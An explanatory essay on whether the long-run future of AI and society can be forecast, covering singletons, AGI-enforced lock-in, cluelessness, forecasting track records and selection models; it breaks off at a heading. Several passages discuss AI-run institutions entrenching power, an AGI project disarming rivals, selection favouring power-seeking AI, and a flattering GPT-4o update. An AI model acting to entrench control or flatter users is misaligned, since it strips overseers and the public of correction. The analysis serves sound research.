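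The view predicts an observable order of events. Wages would first fall as a share of national income while output kept growing, and governments would rely more on taxes from automated firms. Companies that keep people in charge of important decisions would lose business to those that don't. Officials would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Later, public services and civil liberties would deteriorate most in the countries that depend least on their citizens, even where voters object and the AI works as intended.

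The forecast would be weakened if the early signs appeared without the later ones. If wages shrank to a small part of national income for a decade or two, and voters still won generous payments and kept their rights, then something other than need had made institutions serve people. If a country kept laws that slowed automation and remained wealthy and secure, that would count against the claim that governments have no choice. If a few owners and officials grew steadily more powerful and showed no sign of losing control themselves, Davidson's forecast would fit better. But Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, so a defender could say that the later signs are still to come. To make the forecast properly testable, someone would have to say in advance how far a state's dependence on its people must fall, and how soon afterwards their treatment should get worse.

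## The view that one power or lasting institutions could end selection

Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that nobody is in a position to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had concluded in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a single power without rivals could steer evolution away from a bad end. Later writers added that institutions run by AI might hold a chosen course for millions of years. If someone did fix the course in this way, people might one day know roughly what the far future holds.

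### Bostrom's two scenarios

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve minds that run on computers and can copy and alter themselves. In the first, these minds find it cheaper to buy abilities than to have their own. A mind rents one program for arithmetic, then another for planning, and eventually firms assemble whole workers from rented programs. The economy flourishes but may no longer contain anyone conscious.

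In the second scenario the workers may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humour, dancing and friendship take time, and a mind that gives them up can earn more and pay for more copies of itself. Bostrom grants that such activities may have helped our ancestors, partly because the effort they took displayed health and wit. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting a buyer inspect their code, would have less use for them.

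Markets might not prevent either outcome, because employers pay for work, not for the worker's enjoyment of life. Minds that do enjoy life could still own property, and Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which rivals might outcompete them. If both groups start with equal wealth, and theirs grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 4%, their share falls from a half to about an eighth after a century. They have lost influence, but they are seven times as rich and have kept their way of life. They may still lose that later, for the same reasons that Duvenaud worries about people who live off their property.

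Even if nearly every mind wanted its descendants to enjoy life, a single lineage that didn't care could outgrow the rest. One country could tax joyless workers until they no longer had an advantage, but it might then fall behind countries without the tax. Bostrom infers that such a policy would have to apply everywhere to work. A power able to impose it everywhere would decide what made a variant fit, so the whole world would become a breeder scenario.

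### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and to control matters such as taxes and territory.

A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace could each qualify as a singleton. Bostrom would also count a moral code, even without an organisation behind it, if it spread to everyone and coordinated what people did on a world scale. A code that told its followers to favour one another could spread this way, because outsiders would gain by joining once enough people followed it.

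Nick Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His evidence includes a long trend from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. But the trend isn't steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The definition of a singleton is also so broad that we would learn little about how people will live even if the forecast is correct.

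In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies two alternatives to a world government. Rivals might coordinate so firmly that none of them adopts a practice the others want to prevent. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its neighbours did. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, supposing that the ones before it fail, would put that minimum at 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Getting it below 1% would require giving each a chance of nearly 80%.

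Coordination works best between parties that want to avoid the same loss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines beings that want only to grow and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Ordinary rivals in such a race could agree to slow down, since each wants to have something left to use. These beings have no reason to agree, so others would have to stop them from arising or gaining power. Doing so would take something close to Bostrom's single power, at least for this purpose.

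### How an institution could keep its goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove the usual reasons institutions decay. They conclude that an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution first has to store its goals without loss. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a record, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, the computer resets every bit to the value that most of the copies show. Each reset has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of giving a particular bit the wrong value. With eleven copies, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion. A modest number of copies can therefore preserve even a long document, if the copies fail independently.

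A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous, so the institution would also store an AI system that understood the founders' goals. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution. The stored original would check that newer versions' goals hadn't shifted as they learned on the job. AI soldiers and police loyal to the same goals would enforce the rules, so no general could lead a mutiny. In terms of Price's equation, exact copying removes the transmission term, and a power that suppresses every rival removes the variation that selection acts on.

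All this assumes that engineers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution, since a strong enough rival could destroy it. An alien civilisation might also destroy it, and a large enough natural disaster could wipe out every copy at once.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks preserving goals looks very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones. A guardian has to judge whether a cleverer successor still wants the same thing, which is less clear-cut than whether a digit is correct. If the successor's design happens to exploit a flaw in the guardian's reasoning, the guardian will approve it. Older copies with the same flaw will approve it too, so adding more of them doesn't help.

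### Path dependence

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will land while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. He is answering people who think the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade unless it causes extinction.

He looks for effects that are persistent, meaning that they last for a good part of civilisation's remaining life, and path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone otherwise. He sees no sharp line between these effects and lock-in, where values or institutions become so durable that later events hardly change them. Finnveden and colleagues also treat lock-in as a matter of degree, defining it as a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible.

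An AI-enforced constitution is only one route to such a state. If leaders stop ageing, their values no longer die with them. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and staffs the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers might also design the next generation to agree with them, which would leave little need for police. Even without a ruler, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it indefinitely if attackers from other stars couldn't take it.

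MacAskill also thinks leaders could turn temporary power into permanent power. Leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks at each stage. If leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each stage, they have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which takes about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which takes about 10 million. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of keeping power forever.

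Past empires show no sign of having reached a point after which they were safe from collapse. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was as likely to collapse as a young one. At that rate, about 1% would last a thousand years. MacAskill cites the American Constitution as an example of values that may yet last, but it has survived only slightly longer than the average empire in the study.

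Churches have lasted longer. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, although in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had condemned. MacAskill mentions its crusade against the Cathars, a sect that had vanished from Europe by 1350, but the Reformation began less than two centuries later. He also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill uses such cases to show that rulers try to entrench their values, but the cases are also evidence that rulers often fail. He would answer that Mary failed because she died and couldn't control her successor, and that AI might remove this limit. If he is right, the lifespans of past institutions are a poor guide to how long new ones will last.

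MacAskill expects still more stability once society has discovered nearly everything, because new inventions will no longer destabilise rulers. Assadi draws a more worrying conclusion from the same premise. Technology now changes which practices are advantageous before selection has had time to favour any of them, so a slowdown might let selection take effect. Both outcomes are stable, but someone would have chosen the first, while the second would result from selection without anyone choosing it.

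### Forecasting before and after lock-in

Anyone who knew what a lock-in had fixed could forecast the end state with some confidence, but before the lock-in, the outcome might depend on who acts first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government almost by default. The project's governing board would probably decide which goals to give the system. If AI then improved fast enough, the project could disarm other powers, or stop them from building equally strong AI, before they could respond.

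Whether they could respond in time depends heavily on how fast capability grows. A three-month lead is an eightfold advantage if capability doubles every month, but only about a 19% advantage if it doubles every year. A government might also seize a private project, and foreign powers might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. The leaders' beliefs about their rivals matter too. A board that expects a hostile rival to catch up next month might take control at once, whereas one that thinks its rivals are years behind might share the technology.

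MacAskill's own estimate leaves much of the future open. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so the standard deviation would fall by only about 18%. The estimate is his personal judgement and isn't based on a data set.

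People might not recognise a lock-in when it happened. MacAskill suggests that the point of no return could come well before the technology that makes power permanent. A forecaster who did recognise it would still know only about the things it had fixed. If an unbreakable treaty protected every border, the forecaster could easily predict the map a thousand years later, but not what people would believe or how they would earn a living.

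### Selection inside a singleton

Even if one power has no rivals, its own agencies still compete. Suppose a world government runs a hundred security offices and gives more staff to those that uncover more plots. Offices that define plots loosely will find more of them and grow, and new offices will copy their methods. After a few decades the government could be far more suspicious than its founders intended, even if every official and AI system in it was loyal. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels at once, and asks what it would even mean to stop all of it.

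When the mutant particle killed some of Lewontin's moulds, healthy ones lived on. But if a world government's own agencies ruined it, there would be no healthier government to replace it. Bostrom counts this among the main disadvantages of a singleton. Today a badly run state may lose a war, lose its people to emigration, or reform by copying a richer neighbour. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. Running every agency on identical, unchanging AI would remove the variation that selection needs, but systems that never learned would deal badly with new problems.

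Even a stable singleton ends selection only within its reach. By Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens are close enough to challenge it, so to count as one it would have to control settlers like those in Hanson's model. A civilisation that had limited its own growth and weapons to protect what it valued might also lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts this, but he guesses that life is so rare we may never meet aliens.

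### Whether lock-in would be worse than drift

Competition sometimes removes bad arrangements, but a lock-in preserves its founders' mistakes. A government that locked in its values in 1800 might have made slavery permanent. MacAskill considers a dictator especially dangerous because the people most likely to seize such power are also more likely to be cruel, and a dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

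Carlsmith compares suppressing possible rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He also doubts that unrestrained competition would necessarily destroy everything of value. Beings that wanted only power would probably still need intelligence. If consciousness comes with intelligence, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, though perhaps also a lot of suffering. He still thinks the best futures require some limits on competition.

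Those limits needn't be permanent. Forethought proposes that if the first AGI project might become a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under an agreement that expires after a set number of years. The members would then negotiate a better one with advice from AI. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under an interim agreement of this kind. Under Forethought's proposal, each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

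Ten secure years might be enough for a government to cancel the expiry date. The members would have to remain strong enough to enforce that date, for example by keeping separate armed forces, so they would still be rivals to some degree. The far future would also stay hard to forecast, because the members would have deliberately left it undecided.

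## The view that the long run cannot be foreseen, and the forecasting record

Some philosophers and social scientists think nobody could foresee the far future, whether or not people deliberately leave it open. Their arguments count against different kinds of forecast, but most of the arguments are compatible with the directional forecasts that selection supports.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper sketched a proof that nobody can predict the course of history. His premises were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He was attacking the idea, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws from which scholars can work out the future.

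The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Anyone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction he has to describe a wheel, and in doing so he invents it. Popper meant the proof to cover calculating machines as well as people. A powerful computer might work out what a weaker one will find, but it could not work out its own later findings, which will also affect history.

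Popper didn't think this ruled out all social prediction. An economist can still predict that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats if nothing else changes. People can also foresee that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. If a drug company tests 50 unrelated compounds and each has a 10% chance of working, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will work, although nobody can predict which ones.

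So the proof counts against event forecasts that depend on the content of an invention, and against end-state forecasts that assume no invention will upset them. It doesn't count against Dafoe's claim that states with dangerous rivals adopt whatever makes them stronger, because he means the claim to hold for any invention. But life in such a state depends a good deal on which inventions it adopts, and nobody can foresee those in detail. The proof would largely not apply to a society that had already discovered nearly everything, like the one MacAskill imagines.

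### Plans that go wrong

People also fail to foresee consequences that existing knowledge would have revealed. Robert Merton, whose work on simultaneous discovery supports the determinists, listed five sources of unanticipated consequences in a 1936 article. They include ignorance and error, often the error of assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider later effects, or they may act on a basic value without asking what will follow. Merton took an example of the latter from Max Weber, who argued that Protestants worked hard and lived thriftily because their faith required it, and that the wealth they built up then weakened the faith's austerity.

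Merton's fifth source is the prediction itself. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Merton thought this prediction had helped persuade workers to organise, and that their unions had then slowed the process.

A careful forecaster can make some allowance for error and haste. For example, a company that rushes out an assistant because a rival is about to release one may miss a side effect that another month of testing would have revealed. People's reactions to the forecast are harder to allow for. If Kulveit and colleagues convince enough voters that they will lose their influence because of AI, the voters may prevent it, and the forecast will have been useful even though it turned out to be false. People's reactions are less likely to falsify a forecast when nobody can act on it, as with an eclipse, or when anyone who did act would lose to a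 rival.

The British writer David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission of the 1900s concluded that the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

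Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to distrust forecasts of a technology's social effects made early in its development, when they would be most useful. But the dilemma also includes a forecast of a general trend, that a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it. Collingridge therefore advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake.

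### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman asked whether anyone knows enough about the future to judge an act by its consequences. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Such effects needn't be rare, because which child a couple has depends on the moment of conception. A delay of a few minutes can change who is born, and everything those people and their descendants do. Lenman concluded that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

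Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases are harmless. Someone who helps a stranger across the road might cause the birth of a future tyrant, but is just as likely to prevent one. These possibilities cancel out when calculating expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

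In cases of complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect an act to do good in the long run, real reasons to expect harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that save children from malaria. Their work may change the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether this would be good or bad for later generations.

Suppose an act will certainly do 10 units of good soon, and will later do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm. At even odds, its expected value is 10. If the chance of later good is 49%, the expected value falls to −10, and if it is 51%, the expected value rises to 30. So someone who can't tell whether the chance is 49% or 51% can't say whether to act. A law that slows AI development may be such a case, since it could give researchers time to make AI safer or give a less careful country the lead.

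Lenman's argument rules out forecasts of which individuals will exist, or of events that depend on one person's character. But demographers can predict roughly how many people will live in France in 2045 without knowing who will be born, though small chance events can send even identical populations of bacteria in different directions. Greaves's argument is about value. A forecaster might know exactly which AI systems will dominate in a hundred years and still be unable to say whether a law passed today will have done more good than harm.

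### How quickly effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model to test how much such uncertainty matters. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney considers someone who spends money to make a good and lasting state, such as the survival of civilisation, more likely. Later events could make the effort irrelevant. A catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if civilisation had died out, another might have arisen in its place.

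If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that the effort still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). With r at 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 0.0045% after 10,000 years. With r at 1 in 10,000, it is still 37%. In simplified form, the model is:

expected gain = p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the spending raises the probability of the good state, and V(t) is the value of that state in year t. If civilisation stays on Earth and V is constant, the gain is p × V / r. If civilisation spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and the gain is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r then multiplies the gain by about 16, compared with 2 if civilisation stays on Earth.

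Tarsney supposes that a million dollars raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by about 2 in 100 trillion, and that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. On his main assumptions, if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year, the money does more good in expectation than it would in a very good global health charity. For a civilisation that never leaves Earth, r would have to be far lower. The ancient empires that Arbesman studied collapsed at a rate of about 1 in 220 a year, more than thirty times the first limit, though civilisation as a whole may be much sturdier than any empire.

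Nobody knows r, and the fourth power makes this uncertainty matter a great deal. If there is a 1% chance that r is ten times lower than the best guess, that 1% contributes about a hundred times as much expected gain as the other 99%. Tarsney finds that longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views this depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. His model is compatible with forecasts of end states that resist disturbance, but it gives little support to forecasts of anything that later events could easily undo.

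### Scoring old predictions

People have published long-range forecasts for decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to check how well they did, so that Open Philanthropy would know how far to trust its own forecasts. He looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, because the available statistics disagreed or didn't measure quite the same thing. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether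 a correct forecast had been difficult. Forecasters often had little reason to care about accuracy, since nobody planned to check. Few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others. Muehlhauser also doubted that lessons from other people's forecasts would apply to the foundation's, which concerned different things.

Some of the precise forecasts were good. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth rates usually change slowly.

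Muehlhauser (2017) examined *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. The best predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included months of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the book leaves some doubt about what they meant.

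According to Albright, the predictions about computing and communications did much better than the rest, with about 80% correct. He put this down to long, steady falls in the cost of both. If he is right, forecasters did well where a trend continued and badly where their predictions depended on somebody solving a new problem, as we would expect from Popper's argument.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, was more favourable in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had paid a research group, Arb, to score old predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein did badly, but Asimov and Clarke were right on nearly half of the predictions that Arb could judge. Karnofsky thought this was respectable for writers who weren't trying very hard to be accurate, and he saw no reason in it to dismiss careful long-range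 forecasting. But this study also lacked a comparison with a simple method, so we can't tell how impressive nearly half is. His evidence is stronger against the claim that futurists are always wrong than it is for relying on them.

### Bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking precise questions and waiting for the outcomes. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists for the probability that each of about 20 countries would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 survey also covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers with what had happened by 2022.

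A forecast's Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists, so they weren't just predicting proliferation more often. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

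Nuclear programmes may be easier to foresee because they take years and need factories, money and a lasting reason to want a bomb. If so, specialists can extrapolate from causes they can already see. This gives some support to directional forecasts based on rivalry between states, since such rivalries often last for decades.

The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say that they picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. They also show how much the scores depend on luck, since forecasts can be checked against only one history. The specialists had put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the generalists at 13%. There was no such war, so the specialists scored better, but if one had broken out in 2005, the specialists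 would have scored worse.

There is more data on economies. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models on 136 series covering roughly 150 years, including growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. Each model gave a range that should have contained the true average over the coming years 68% of the time. For growth and similar variables, a model in which the variable drifts back towards its usual level came reasonably close to 68% at 10 and 25 years. For interest rates, which tend to stray further from their usual level, assuming that the present level would continue, with growing uncertainty, worked better. No model was reliable at 50 years.

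A model can achieve this sort of reliability by giving a wide range, so its forecasts may not be precise. The failure at 50 years is also hard to interpret, because Lunsford and West used the first 48 years of each series to fit the models, leaving only about two separate 50-year periods for testing.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions about dangers to humanity, and by mid-2025 the correct answers to 38 were known.

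Four of those questions concerned how well AI would do on mathematics problems (the MATH benchmark), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

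| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI continued to advance faster than forecast after that. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at 5%. In November, mathematicians had a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. One of the tournament's questions, whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, is still open. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

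These misses are not fully independent. If general progress in AI is faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate nearly every benchmark at once, so four bad forecasts may amount to little more than one. But in an earlier experiment, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and is described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

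Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and expect little to change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that this habit works well over a few months but may mislead them over decades. But in the same tournament, superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters can't correct these errors just by assuming that all technology will move faster than people think.

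The forecasters were mainly wrong about how fast and how far things would move. A forecast only that AI would improve at mathematics, or that carbon removal would remain small compared with the world's emissions, would have been right, but a government could not have worked out from either how soon to act.

The participants who were most accurate on short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate, so short-range skill didn't settle the arguments about the long run either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Individual participants also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.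 The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may eventually be better at forecasting than people. In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026, and they did so slightly earlier. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

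The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that current systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the institute acknowledges the problem and has planned a new human round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that some of the questions come from prediction markets and that forecasters see the current market price. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market.

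Live contests avoid the first problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance, whereas in the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best bots and the best people now seem to forecast about equally well.

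Nobody knows how well AI forecasting bots do over decades. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked two of them for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake. The bots also put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who would like such a treaty, admits that he refused to believe the bots when their forecasts contradicted his views.

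There may be a limit to how much any forecaster can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Even an excellent weather forecast is of little use beyond about 15 days. The results so far fit their prediction, but they also fit a steady improvement that happens to have reached the human level this year. Results from the next year or two should be more informative.

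AI offers a way around the long wait that made Tetlock's study rare. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before, say, 1990, and ask it to forecast the next 25 years. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data. But the test would cover decades in which people did almost all the research, and a model that forecasts the 1990s well might do badly in a period when AI makes most of the discoveries. Popper's proof applies most directly to such a period, since the forecasting system would have to predict the later results of systems like itself.

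Governments would also want to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Such conditional forecasts are harder. About a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Its researchers are now using a computer strategy game in which, unlike with a real treaty, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

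### Adjusting instead of predicting

People don't always need to foresee the long run to prepare for it. A town preparing for rising seas can strengthen its defences a little, look at the latest measurements and decide again. But a farmer who has planted wheat can't switch to another crop two months later, so a forecast for the whole season is valuable. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied choices like the town's, and the American Economic Association summarises their results in *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021).

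In their model, a planner does better the more closely her choices fit current conditions. Each period, she receives new forecasts for every future date. Changing course carries a penalty that grows faster than the size of the change. If it grows with the square, for example, one change of 4 units carries a penalty of 16, while four changes of 1 unit carry a total penalty of 4. A good long-range forecast therefore has some value, because it lets her start early and move gradually.

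Millner and Heyen nevertheless found that accurate short-range forecasts can be worth much more than long-range ones, sometimes even when changing course is expensive. The planner will have better forecasts of distant events as they get closer. If changing course cost nothing, she would not need long-range forecasts.

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o because it noticed the problem and had an older model ready. It didn't need to predict how flattery would develop in the long run. A regulator could take the same approach to many of the traits that selection might favour in AI, by testing for them every few months and requiring companies to correct them. This would work even if nobody could say which trait would appear next, provided that the tests could detect it and companies couldn't escape the rules by moving abroad.

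The approach depends on people being able to change course later without too much difficulty or expense. They can't do so after an extinction or a lock-in, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that changing course will become harder and more expensive for other uses of AI as well. Suppose a tax office hands its work to AI, dismisses its clerks and closes the college that trained them. Ten years later, an accurate forecast that the system will fail next month would be of little use, because the office would have nobody who knows how to collect the taxes.

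## What mathematical models predict about selection on AI

Hendrycks expects selection to leave AI systems that care only about spreading, while Heylighen expects it to leave submissive ones. Both assume that selection leads toward a particular outcome, and mathematical models can test that assumption. They can show what follows from a set of rules and which rule a forecast depends on, though not what real AI companies will do. One can then ask whether anybody could check that rule against real-world evidence.

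### A tree of designs

Harris, of University College London, asked what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Such systems could change almost everything about their design in one generation, and would hardly ever return to an old design because so many others are possible. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs.

Harris therefore arranges the possible designs in a tree that never stops branching. Each program has some probability of proposing each successor on its branches. These probabilities follow from the program's code, and nobody controls them. But people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

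In such a tree, a program's own fitness poorly predicts its lineage's growth. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 1.5. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown about fivefold and B's about 38-fold. Harris measures long-run success by the "lineage exponent", the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each future generation. If average fitness alternates between 4 and 1, the lineage quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2 rather than the arithmetic mean, 2.5.

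A lineage whose exponent is lower than the whole population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of it, however well it does at first. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The steps halve in size each generation, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. A lineage that steps down in the first generation can never get above 1, and one that steps down later has a higher limit that is still below 2. In the long run, only the line that has always stepped up has surviving descendants.

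The lineage exponent would be an excellent basis for a forecast, but nobody can measure it because it depends on every later generation, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. Popper's argument therefore applies to it directly. A company can measure how well a model sells this year, but this gives only the first of the endless series of numbers that determine the exponent.

### When fitness has to rise

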